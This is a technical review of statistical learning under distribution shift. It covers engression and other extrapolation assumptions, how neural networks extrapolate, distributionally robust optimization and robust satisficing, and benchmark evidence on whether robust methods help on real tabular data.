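Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, use extrapolation uncertainty to measure how much an assumption helps. The extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions is the most that two of its functions can differ within a distance δ of the source inputs if they agree on all of the source inputs. It is zero for linear functions, 2Lδ for functions whose slope never exceeds L in absolute value, and infinite for increasing functions, which can rise at any rate.

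A limit L on the function's slope is enough to make a worst-case prediction, but that prediction is very cautious. At a distance δ beyond the largest source input, the function can lie anywhere within Lδ of its last known value, so predicting that value gives the smallest worst-case error. Random forests, which average many decision trees, extrapolate this way by default. *Progression* (2024) reports that extending the forest's fit linearly was much more accurate on square-root, quadratic and cubic test functions, though it still had clear limits on the last two.

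### Assumptions about the form of the function

Two linear functions with coefficients β and β′ agree on the source if (β − β′)ᵀX is always zero there. If the matrix E_P[XXᵀ] has full rank, this agreement implies β = β′, so the source data determine the function everywhere. Ge and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about the Fisher information in other parametric models.

If the source inputs don't have full rank, even a linear function can be impossible to extrapolate. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the source data and the output is twice their common value. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all fit perfectly, but at the target input (1, 0) they predict 2, 0 and 1.

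The choice of formula matters more as the target inputs move further from the training inputs. Aguilar and colleagues compare x² with 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between. At x = 10, they are 100 and 262,144. In one experiment, the training data came from x² plus noise, with inputs from 1 to 2. A line fitted to log y against log x, which suits a power law, had an average error of 1.0% on the training range and 3.2% on inputs from 2 to 10. A line fitted to log y against x, which suits an exponential, had an average error of 3.2% on the training range and more than 9,999% on inputs from 2 to 10.

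Additive functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, allow any shape in each input but no interactions between inputs. They satisfy

f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0),

so a learner who has seen each input vary alone can predict combinations that never occurred. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) adds a limit on the slopes, which makes the possible error depend on the distance in each input separately. A target may then be far from every source observation and still be predictable, as long as each of its values is familiar. But the source must let the inputs vary separately. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the data reveal only the sum of f₁ and f₂.

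### Noise that enters before the function

The usual regression model adds noise to the function's output, so that Y = g(X) + η. Engression instead assumes that the noise is added to the input, so that Y = g(X + η). For example, patients given the same dose of a drug may absorb different amounts. Patients who absorb an unusually large amount of the largest dose show how the body would respond to a dose larger than any in the data.

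Suppose g is increasing and the noise is independent of X with median zero. The median of Y at x is then g(x), and the 90th percentile is g(x + h), where h is the 90th percentile of the noise. Plotted against x, the 90th-percentile curve is the median curve shifted left by h, so the learner can find h by comparing the two curves within the source's range. The source data determine the 90th percentile up to their largest input x_max, so they also determine g up to x_max + h.

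Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression, by using every percentile, recovers g up to x_max + η_max, where η_max is the largest value of the noise, so noisier data allow further extrapolation. If the noise enters after g, the percentile curves differ only by vertical shifts and contain no information about g beyond x_max.

With squared loss the learner needs the mean of Y, which is harder to extrapolate than the median because it depends on g at every noise value. Suppose the slope of g lies between 0 and L and the noise is uniform between −2 and 2. One unit beyond the data, Shen and Meinshausen's formula gives an uncertainty of L/8 in the mean, compared with L for ordinary regression.

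To fit the model, engression trains a neural network G that takes x and a random number ε and produces a simulated output. Training minimises

E|Y − G(X, ε)| − ½ E|G(X, ε) − G(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term alone would make the network predict the median every time. Subtracting the second term rewards variation, and the whole expression is lowest when the simulated outputs have the true distribution.

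The guarantee fails if the noise enters after the function is applied, but the consequences can be mild. Shen and Meinshausen analyse a quadratic relation of this kind with source data at only two inputs. Engression approaches the straight line through the two average outputs, while quadratic least squares has infinitely many solutions and can be wrong by any amount at other inputs.

A 2023 study tested engression on 59 real prediction tasks with one input each, from fields such as climate science, ecology and public health. For each task, the study split the input range at five different points, and at each split it trained on one side and tested on the other, in both directions. This gave 590 comparisons. The table shows how often each method's squared error on the test side exceeded the lowest error by the stated margin. The neural networks' settings were chosen by cross-validation.

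| Method | More than 30% above the lowest | More than 100% above the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 12% | 3% |
| Neural network, absolute loss | 22% | 9% |
| Neural network, squared loss | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

For nearly every pair of variables, Shen and Meinshausen predicted each variable from the other, so engression's noise assumption must have been at least partly wrong in many of the tasks. That makes engression's results more impressive. The linear model also did better than the squared-loss network, perhaps because many of these relations stay close to linear beyond the training range.

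Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, combine early noise with additive structure. They consider source data in which only one input varies at a time, such as tests of single drugs, and targets that combine several. Their model adds interaction terms of the form g(βᵀX + h(ε)) to an additive function. They prove that, under strict conditions, single-input data determine the response to every combination. Their main theorem excludes polynomial interaction functions, for example, and the neural network they fit does not enforce all the conditions.

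The evidence from drug screens is mixed. Errors here are in units of the variance of the training outputs. On a screen of 38 cancer drugs, the method had an error of 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression, 1.68 for an additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary network. On a larger screen of 101 drugs, the additive network did best with 0.73, and the new method (0.82) did no better than the ordinary network (0.81). Šola and colleagues also predicted how well combinations of training settings would work for small neural networks, using only 39 observations per task. Their method had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, but on the eighth its error was nearly twice that of engression.

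### Targets near a low-dimensional surface

A target distribution can lie inside the source's range and still have no density ratio. For example, one person's handwritten digits vary in only a few ways, so they lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the much larger space of digit images. The source produces images near this surface but puts zero probability on the surface itself, so the density-ratio weights are undefined.

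Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, show how much these neighbours are worth when f* is smooth and the learner also has some labelled target data. Let D be the number of inputs, d the dimension of the surface and s the smoothness of f*. Leaving out constants, n source observations are worth

n^((2s+d)/(2s+D))

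labelled observations from the target. With s = 2, d = 2 and D = 10, a million source observations are worth about 370 target ones.

The target inputs need not lie exactly on the surface. If N is the number of target observations plus this equivalent number from the source, they can be up to about N^(−1/(2s+d)) away from it without changing the rate. With N = 1,000 in the same example, that distance is 0.32, where inputs range from −1 to 1. Without any target labels, however, the rate is the ordinary one for D inputs. The surface makes density ratios unnecessary, but it does not reduce the amount of source data needed. It also does not permit extrapolation, since the source must still produce inputs near each target input.

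### Are large models approximately well-specified?

Within the range of the training inputs, theory supports the view of Ge and colleagues that large modern models are close enough to well-specified for unweighted fitting to work. In *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026) prove that, for quantile regression and the Huber loss, unweighted deep networks reach the best possible convergence rate, up to logarithmic factors, when f* is smooth and the density ratio is bounded. They prove the same for a reweighted network when the ratio is unbounded but has finite moments of every order.

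But the optimality result of Ge and colleagues also requires a single best fit to the source data. A network with more parameters than observations can usually fit the data perfectly in many ways, and these fits can differ outside the source. Shen and Meinshausen cite a 2023 result by Dong and Ma, who found two-layer networks that match exactly on one distribution but differ greatly on a wider one.

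A more flexible model class therefore fits better within the source's range but constrains predictions less outside it. A line through the origin may fit badly at source inputs 1 and 2, but its slope determines the prediction at input 3. The class of all functions can fit perfectly at 1 and 2 but allows any value at 3. In the bound C ε² on ERM's misspecification error, a larger model reduces ε, but C, the largest density ratio, is infinite when the target leaves the source's range. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that most theory of transfer between distributions does not cover cases where the source and target share no inputs.

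### How neural networks extrapolate

Training still selects one of the many functions that fit the training data, and the network's activation function largely determines how that function continues beyond the training inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it continues as a straight line beyond its last breakpoint. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this with networks trained on x² between −3 and 3. More data cut the error inside that range almost tenfold, because training placed the breakpoints better, but the outermost pieces still continued as straight lines outside it. A network that matched the curve and its slope at x = 3 would predict 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

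Networks with tanh or sigmoid activations instead approach a constant exponentially fast far from the training range, as Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*. In their experiments, combining subnetworks of different depths reduced the extrapolation error from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine curve and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic. On a tanh curve, which does flatten, the error rose from 0.002 to 0.008. On electricity data, the gain was 23% for the shortest test window and only 1% for the longest. The networks were small, and the electricity figures average only three runs.

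Aguilar and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments in 2026, comparing models with similar errors inside the training range. They trained on a sine curve between −π and π and tested from π to 3π. They also predicted the orbital periods of planets around other stars, training on 1,881 planets close to their stars and testing on 481 further out. A third test used simulated chemical reactions at concentrations outside the training range. Each error is an average, expressed as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

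| Task | Model | Inputs | Error in range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Sine curve | Neural network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Orbital periods | Neural network | Distance and star's mass | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Orbital periods | Neural network | Logarithms of both | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Orbital periods | Linear regression | Logarithms of both | 4.2% | 3.8% |
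| Reactions | Neural network | Concentrations | 0.5% | 24.4% |
| Reactions | Neural network | Concentrations and products | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Reactions | Linear regression | Concentrations and products | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The sine and cosine inputs succeed because every target input has the same sine and cosine as some source input, so the network only has to interpolate. Logarithms do not remove the need to extrapolate, since the logarithm of a larger distance is still outside the training range. The learner also needs a model that continues in a straight line, because Kepler's third law is linear in logarithms. The linear regression estimated the law's exponents as 1.493 and −0.493, close to the true values of 1.5 and −0.5.

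Pretraining on other data did not remove the need for an assumption. TabPFN, a network pretrained for prediction from tables, had an error of 226% on the sine task with x as its input and 0.1% with the sine and cosine as inputs. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, had an error of only 8.9% using the raw series. But when the data came from a ninth-degree polynomial that almost matches the sine curve on the training range, TimesFM still continued it as a sine wave and had an error of 99.8%. Its pretraining apparently supplied the assumption that the pattern repeats, which is false for the polynomial.

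An assumption that is only partly right can do more harm than none. In a test with four periodic inputs that interact, Aguilar and colleagues gave the network the correct sine and cosine features for only some of the inputs. Its error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 when it had no such features. Other mistakes did less harm. Features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.26, compared with 0.008 for the correct features and 0.55 for none. Inside the training range, however, their error was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 for the correct features, so choosing features by their fit to the source data would have favoured the wrong frequency.

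Holding back data from the edge of the source's range gives a better indication. Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among four sets of features for a sine curve, two of them polynomial. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out observations at random, selected the correct set in 81% of 300 trials and a polynomial set in the rest. Validation on inputs just beyond the training window selected the correct set every time. This method can select only from structures someone has already proposed, and it cannot detect changes in the relation beyond the range of the held-back data.

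## Can the range of plausible shifts be set well?

A worst-case guarantee does not apply if the target distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, but a set that is too large reduces accuracy. Source data alone are of little use in choosing the set.

### Radii that shrink as data grow

When DRO is used to counter overfitting, its radius can shrink as the sample comes to resemble P more closely, but a lasting shift does not shrink as the sample improves. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that the right radius for such a shift depends partly on how much risk the learner will accept, so choosing it is not purely a statistical problem.

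*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) notes that some ambiguity sets reflect only sampling variability and assume no shift. Suppose the set is a Wasserstein ball around the source with radius 1/√n, and the target is at a distance of 0.5 from the source. The radius is 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 10,000, so more data moves the edge of the ball further from the target.

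The same thing happens with χ² balls, where DRO adds √ρ times the standard deviation of the risk. With a radius of ρ/n, this penalty shrinks like 1/√n and the fit approaches ERM. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed, which preserves the protection but makes estimation harder as the ball grows. They also doubt that users can justify one choice of divergence over another.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) prove in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* that, for Wasserstein balls, the worst-case loss computed from the sample is an upper bound on the true risk with high probability. Their result avoids the slow rates usual in high dimensions and can cover shifts that occur when the model is used. It does not show whether ERM would have done better on the same target.

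### Bounds on the risk in the actual target

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li and colleagues bound the excess risk on one particular target instead of the worst case. They assume that the data and the loss are bounded, and that moving an observation by one unit changes the loss by at most L. Let d be the type-1 Wasserstein distance, and let J_P and J_Q be the lowest risks in the model class on the source and the target. The excess target risk of ERM is then at most

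L · d(P, Q) + (J_P − J_Q) + sampling error.

For DRO with a ball B_r of radius r around the source, the bound is

L · d(B_r, Q) + Λ_r + (J_P − J_Q) + sampling error,

where d(B_r, Q) is the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball. The penalty Λ_r is the most that the adversary can raise the risk of the best source predictor without leaving the ball. It grows with r, while the sampling errors fall like 1/√n.

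Suppose L = 2, the target is at distance 0.5 and the radius is 0.2. The shift term is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 for ERM and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 for DRO. The penalty can be as large as 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which would cancel the gain. If the risk of the best source predictor rises by only 1 per unit of movement, the penalty is at most 0.2 and the DRO total is at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

The bounds show the benefits and drawbacks of a larger radius, but they cannot rank DRO and ERM. Both are only upper bounds, so a lower total for DRO would not prove that it does better. With unlimited data, ERM also satisfies the DRO bound. It returns the best source predictor, whose risk rises by at most Λ_r from the source to the nearest distribution in the ball, and by at most L · d(B_r, Q) from there to the target.

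In an example from the same paper, restated as regression, the output is always 1, and the learner fits a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, using absolute error. The source input is always 1, so ERM selects a slope of 1. DRO selects the same slope for every radius below 1, so the two methods have the same risk on every target. At a target input of 1.5 and a radius of 0.2, the DRO bound is the sum of a shift term of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.2, which equals the 0.5 for ERM.

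### Naming an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a reference loss τ. The learner looks for the predictor with the smallest k such that

E_Q′[loss] ≤ τ + k · d(Q′, P̂) for every distribution Q′,

where P̂ is the source sample. The loss may exceed τ under a shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. If τ is the lowest average loss on the sample plus a tolerance ε, Li and colleagues obtain a bound like the one for ERM, with k · d(P, Q) + ε in place of L · d(P, Q). The factor k is never larger than L, and a larger tolerance can reduce it.

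In the example with a constant output, a tolerance of 0.2 lowers the slope to 0.8. This reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2 at an input of 1.5, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 at an input of 0.5. Satisficing therefore helps here if the inputs increase and hurts if they decrease.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) presents not having a radius as an advantage, since the learner need not decide in advance how far the target might be. But the learner must still choose the reference loss τ, and a poor choice can do as much damage as a poor radius. A reference loss may simply be easier to discuss with the people who will use the model.

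Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, use a similar reversal to evaluate a model, estimating the smallest shift that pushes its performance past an acceptable limit. If that limit is a risk of 1 in the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and outputs 1 and 4, ERM's line exceeds it once input 2 makes up about half the target, while the line with b = 1.5 never does. A user who cannot name a radius may still be able to judge whether input 2 could become that common.

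### Knowing the size or the direction of the shift

Li and colleagues compare DRO and satisficing when the learner knows something about the shift. If the learner knows the shift's size but not its direction, DRO can use that size as its radius, so the ball contains the target and the shift term disappears. For satisficing, they set τ to the worst loss of the ERM fit over the same ball. The penalties are then about equal in large samples, but satisficing still has a shift term of k · d(P, Q), so the bounds favour DRO.

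If the learner knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, the guess determines one nominal target. DRO uses the distance to that target as its radius, and satisficing uses ERM's loss on that target as τ. Satisficing has the smaller penalty because DRO guards against shifts in every direction. Satisficing also has the smaller shift term if the guessed distance is at most a fraction 1 − k/L of the true distance, which is one half when L = 2 and k = 1. When the guess is right or too large, DRO has no shift term but still has the larger penalty, so the comparison is undecided.

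They tested these rules on a problem of stocking two products before demand is known. Each unit of surplus costs 1, and each unit of shortage costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. For shifts of known size in 500 random directions, DRO generally led to lower costs than satisficing, and satisficing did worse than ERM overall. DRO gained most when demand rose for the second product, because it stocks more of that product to avoid the costlier shortages.

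When the direction of the shift was known, the results depended on which product's demand rose. If it was mainly the second product's, both robust methods could beat ERM when the guess was far too small, and satisficing could beat DRO. If demand rose mainly for the first product, satisficing quickly became worse than ERM as the guess grew, and DRO also became worse than ERM when the guess was far too large. In a larger simulation with ten stores, satisficing again cost less than DRO after a large underestimate. After an overestimate, DRO did much worse than both other methods when early orders were cheap, but could beat satisficing when they were expensive.

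These simulations show that the shape of the set can matter more than its radius. Li and colleagues let the adversary change only the average demands of a normal distribution. With an unrestricted type-1 ball, DRO would have ordered the same stock as ERM at every radius, because the adversary could raise the cost by the same amount whatever the learner ordered. The simulations shift the demand itself and contain no inputs, so they do not test covariate shift.

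### Building knowledge into the set

A learner may know a few averages of the target distribution without having any data from it. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, give the example of a heart-disease study that includes too many elderly men, when the average age in the general population is known to lie between 40 and 45. They select the distribution closest to the source in Kullback–Leibler divergence among those that satisfy such constraints. If the constraints involve only inputs, this amounts to reweighting the source by a function of the inputs, so the relation between X and Y stays fixed.

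Suppose the ages in the study are normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. The closest permitted distribution has a mean of 45, and the weights are exp(−0.15(age − 52.5)). A 45-year-old then counts about 3 times as much as an average observation, and a 75-year-old about 0.03 times. The average squared weight is 9.5, so 1,000 weighted observations carry about as much information as 105 unweighted ones. Knowing the average age removes the need to estimate a density ratio, but the study still has few younger people.

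Sutter and colleagues then place a ball of radius r around the reweighted sample to guard against sampling error, and keep only distributions that satisfy the constraints. As the sample size n grows, the chance that the risk exceeds the worst-case value falls roughly like e^(−rn). No other method in the class they study gives a smaller upper bound on the risk with the same guarantee in large samples. But the guarantee is for the selected distribution, which may not be the target, because different distributions can satisfy the same constraints. For example, a population made up of people in their twenties and seventies can also have an average age of 45.

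In a simulated covariate shift, the method predicted about as well as importance weighting with the true density ratio, and its results varied less. Another test used real heart-disease records, with 20 training patients from the oldest fifth of the men. For some radii, the method was nearly as accurate as a model trained on all 303 patients. However, it used nearly exact averages for the whole dataset, including the rate of heart disease, and a learner without target outcomes would not know that rate.

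Knowing which variables can change also helps set the range. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) lets the user choose which conditional distributions may shift and by how much. Causal knowledge can guide this choice. For example, a change in laboratory testing should not alter patients' ages, so a set that allowed this would contain implausible shifts. But if doctors order a test because they suspect a disease, a change in testing also changes the probability of disease given an order, which is a concept shift. To keep f* fixed, the learner can vary only the marginal distributions of the inputs and their conditional distributions given other inputs.

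Knowledge can also determine how far the adversary may move each observation in a Wasserstein ball. In a portfolio problem from Blanchet and colleagues, option prices indicate how volatile the market expects each return to be. If a return's expected volatility is twice the average, the penalty for moving it is halved, so the adversary can move it 1.4 times as far for the same penalty. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets separate limits for covariate shift and concept shift. Its covariate part moves inputs while keeping labels fixed, so the earlier objection to Wasserstein sets applies to it.

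Limits on the weights are useful for choosing features as well as for fitting a predictor. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) considers a manufacturer that must decide which sensors to build into a product before each user refits a sparse linear model at home. The weight of each observation can vary between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, and the weights must average 1. The method removes a sensor only if it can prove that no permitted weighting would give that sensor a non-zero coefficient, so it may keep some unnecessary sensors.

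In tests on 16 datasets, the share of removable features fell as the permitted shift grew, but the shifts were very small. The largest corresponds to a δ of about 1/n, so in a housing dataset with 506 observations the weights varied by only about 0.2%. By comparison, guarding against every subpopulation that makes up a tenth of the source requires weights of up to 10.

### Why source validation selects too little robustness

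Practitioners usually choose a setting such as r by cross-validation, and Sutter and colleagues note that this is common practice for their radius. But cross-validation on held-out source data estimates the source risk, which the best source fit minimises by definition. A positive radius can lower this risk by reducing overfitting, but this benefit fades as the sample grows.

In the example with inputs 1 and 2, ERM's slope is 1.31 and its source risk is 0.277. Raising the slope by 0.1 lowers the squared error at input 2 from 1.92 to 1.40 and increases the source risk by only 0.013. Near its minimum, the source risk rises with the square of the change in slope, while the error at input 2 falls roughly in proportion to the change. Cross-validation with enough data would still select 1.31 and forgo this protection.

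Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found the same pattern between the mean and the variance of an investor's utility. They estimated performance by resampling 50 monthly returns on ten assets. The mean was highest with no robustness, so the usual tuning, which selects for the mean, would have selected plain ERM. Moderate robustness cut the variance by 42% and lowered the mean by only 0.07%.

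The opposite habit is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio example, Gotoh and colleagues found that these levels gave very cautious solutions. They recommend plotting the mean against the variance for a range of settings and choosing a point where the variance has fallen a lot and the mean very little. This method no longer neglects variance, but the plot still comes from resampled source data, so it cannot show how far the target distribution will shift.

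### What held-out environments can correct

With several environments, the learner can hold out a whole environment, train on the others and measure the error on the one left out. Duan and colleagues use this method to choose their two limits. It tests the model under a real shift, so the learner can choose a level of robustness that ordinary cross-validation would reject. But the chosen radius suits shifts between the training environments, which may be smaller than the shift to the target or in a different direction. Kostin and colleagues showed that if the training environments never varied in some direction, the learner cannot use them to determine the risk of a shift in that direction.

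Hospital data suggest that the gains also depend on the target hospital. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, boosted trees predicted creatinine, a measure of kidney function. An anchor penalty γ above 1 reduced the squared error by about 1% on four of the new datasets and by about 3% at a children's unit. With a linear model, the hospitals with clear gains were partly different. A penalty tuned on one held-out hospital may therefore be wrong for another.

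Zaveri (November 2026) reports a stricter test in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, using a rule for choosing among 64 training configurations for image classifiers. The rule kept the 16 configurations that did best in ordinary validation, then selected the one with the highest score, defined as average accuracy across held-out environments minus the standard deviation. Zaveri developed the rule on two benchmarks and fixed it before testing it on 14 target environments from two others.

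Compared with ordinary validation, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.097 percentage points (95% interval −0.685 to 0.960). Accuracy rose in five environments and fell in nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. In an earlier experiment on product reviews, a rule that gave extra weight to the worst held-out environment lowered accuracy in nine of ten repetitions. The configurations differed in settings such as the learning rate, not in the radius of an ambiguity set, so this is indirect evidence about DRO. But it shows that a good score on held-out environments may not carry over to a new one.

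Data from the target would make the range much easier to set. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses additional observations from the target population to correct a previously fitted model and to set the radius around the corrected distribution. The radius then has to cover only the remaining calibration error and the error from approximating a distribution with simulated cases. Both errors shrink as the samples grow, so here the radius can shrink toward zero even though the target differs from the source.

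## Do real shifts leave the relation fixed, and do robust methods then help?

Pure covariate shift is an assumption that real data can test. Nearly all the large comparisons concern classification, where Y is 0 or 1 and f*(x) is the probability that Y = 1 at input x. Covariate shift means the same thing in classification as in regression, but accuracy is a coarser measure than squared error. If the probability at some input falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a classifier that guesses 1 is still optimal there, but a regression model that predicts 0.9 is now off by 0.3.

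### Splitting a drop in performance

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) measure how much of a model's extra error comes from new inputs and how much from a changed relation. In one example, they train a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

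We can compare the relation in the two states only for kinds of people who live in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared input distribution S, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the source and target densities. S puts most weight on inputs common in both states. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's conditional risks at x under the source and target relations. The total rise in risk is the sum of three parts.

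| Part of the rise | Formula | Remedy that Cai and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar inputs that the model finds hard | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | Reweight the source data |
| A changed relation at shared inputs | E_S[R_Q − R_P] | Label new target data, or record other inputs |
| Poor performance on inputs that are rare or absent in the source | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | Collect data on those inputs |

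To illustrate the sum with invented figures, suppose 80% of people in the source and 20% in the target are under 50, so that S weights the two age groups equally. The model's error rates for younger and older people are 29% and 34% in the source, and 35% and 40% in the target. The overall error then rises from 30% to 39%, the same nine points as in the census example. The changed relation accounts for 6 points and each of the other parts for 1.5. Reweighting the source by age could not remove those 6 points, because the reweighted data would still follow the source relation.

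To estimate the parts, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, each source observation gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of coming from the target. Unlike density ratios, these weights stay bounded as long as the two distributions overlap. The method needs labelled target data, but only enough to evaluate a model, which is much less than training one requires.

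The decomposition tests the fixed-relation premise only indirectly, because it measures changes in loss. With squared loss, a rise in the noise variance adds to the changed-relation part even if f* stays the same. A change in f* can also raise the loss at some inputs and lower it at others, so the average barely changes. And if the relation changes only at inputs that the source rarely covers, the decomposition attributes most of the increase in loss to input shift, because it evaluates those inputs under the target relation.

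Whether the relation stays fixed also depends on which inputs the dataset includes. Cai and colleagues suggest looking for additional inputs that make the relation similar in both states. Adding them would turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, as in Storkey's smoking example.

### How often the relation changes

The broadest evidence comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that concept shifts, in which the relation itself changes, were the most common kind. They point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, so conclusions about which algorithms work may not hold under concept shift.

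The same four researchers later rebuilt the study around 60,000 configurations, including DRO and methods for imbalanced data. In the rebuilt study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), concept shifts were again the most common, and robust methods did no better than standard ones. The underlying model, such as boosted trees or a neural network, and the tuning of its settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which compares five DRO methods, also describes DRO as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

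These studies are strong evidence against assuming a fixed relation in tables of this kind. Income records, for example, leave out many causes of the outcome, and those causes can differ between states. Five datasets cannot show how often the relation changes elsewhere, and in the earlier drone and planet examples, physics keeps it fixed.

A business can change the relation itself. Duan and colleagues describe a model that predicted which new customers of an American online retailer would not buy again within a year. It was trained on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" offer, after years in which discounts had never exceeded 20%. Before the campaign, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave, but afterwards they were less likely to.

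Duan and colleagues inferred this reversal by comparing a model fitted to customers from before the campaign with one fitted to customers from after it. They also found that the two groups hardly overlapped in their recorded features. This alone can make the models disagree, since each has to extrapolate to the other's customers. The reversal is plausible, but comparing only similar customers, as in the method of Cai and colleagues, would give better evidence for it.

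### The TableShift benchmark

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) was an early large test of robust methods on tabular data. It covers 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes, from areas such as health, finance and education. It compares 19 methods, including boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, DRO and methods that learn from multiple environments. The learner had no information about the target distribution.

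No method consistently beat the standard models. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but they were less accurate on the source. A narrower gap does not by itself make a model better. A model that scores 76% on the source and 74% on the target has a smaller gap than one that scores 80% and 75%, but it is less accurate on both.

Across the tasks and methods, source accuracy and the change in the distribution of outcomes together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. We can't infer from this whether the relation changed, because a pure covariate shift can also change how often each outcome occurs, as the smoking ban does.

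For TableShift, Gardner and colleagues required public, real-world data and a significant drop in accuracy for well-tuned standard models. They describe almost all real shifts as an unknown mixture of changes in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them. Duan and colleagues argue that the benchmark mostly measures covariate shift because its designers made sure that stable features exist, but the published selection rules contain no such condition. TableShift therefore shows how well methods perform under harmful shifts of unknown type. It cannot show how often shifts do harm, because tasks without a significant drop were excluded. The drops ranged from about 1 percentage point, for predicting income in a new region, to 34 points, for predicting students' answers at new schools.

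The comparison also mixes the effect of the training objective with the effect of the model type. Every DRO method in it trained a plain neural network, while the standard models included boosted trees, which often do better on tabular data whatever the objective. The fairest test compares DRO with ERM on the same network.

### Tabular foundation models

Newer models have changed what counts as a standard method. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many synthetic datasets. It takes a labelled table as context and predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, compared it with DRO and other methods on five classification benchmarks: predicting high incomes, bank deposits, credit defaults, online purchases and long taxi rides. They also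 trained models on census income data from one of three US states and tested them on another.

For each yes-or-no attribute, such as sex, Kim and colleagues split the test data into four groups by attribute and true outcome. The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy among the four groups, and the mean score is the average of the four accuracies, with each group weighted equally. They then average each score over the attributes. In the shopping data, about 85% of visits end without a purchase, so a model that always predicts "no purchase" is right about 85% of the time, but its mean score is 50% and its worst-group score is zero.

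| Method | Five benchmarks: mean | Five benchmarks: worst group | Between states: mean | Between states: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 72.8 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 64.1 |
| χ²-DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 | 74.8 | 61.2 |
| TabPFN | 73.8 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
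| TabPFN, group DRO with estimated groups | 79.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| Neural network, group DRO with true groups | 76.5 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| TabICL, balanced context with true groups | 80.1 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 76.2 |

On the five benchmarks, χ²-DRO raised the worst-group score by about 3 points over the ERM network and lowered the mean by about 2. The worst-group advantage is fragile because both methods' worst-group scores varied by about 2 points between training runs. Kim and colleagues also trained the ERM network themselves but took the scores for the three divergence-based DRO methods from an earlier study. On shifts between states, χ²-DRO did worse than the ERM network on both measures.

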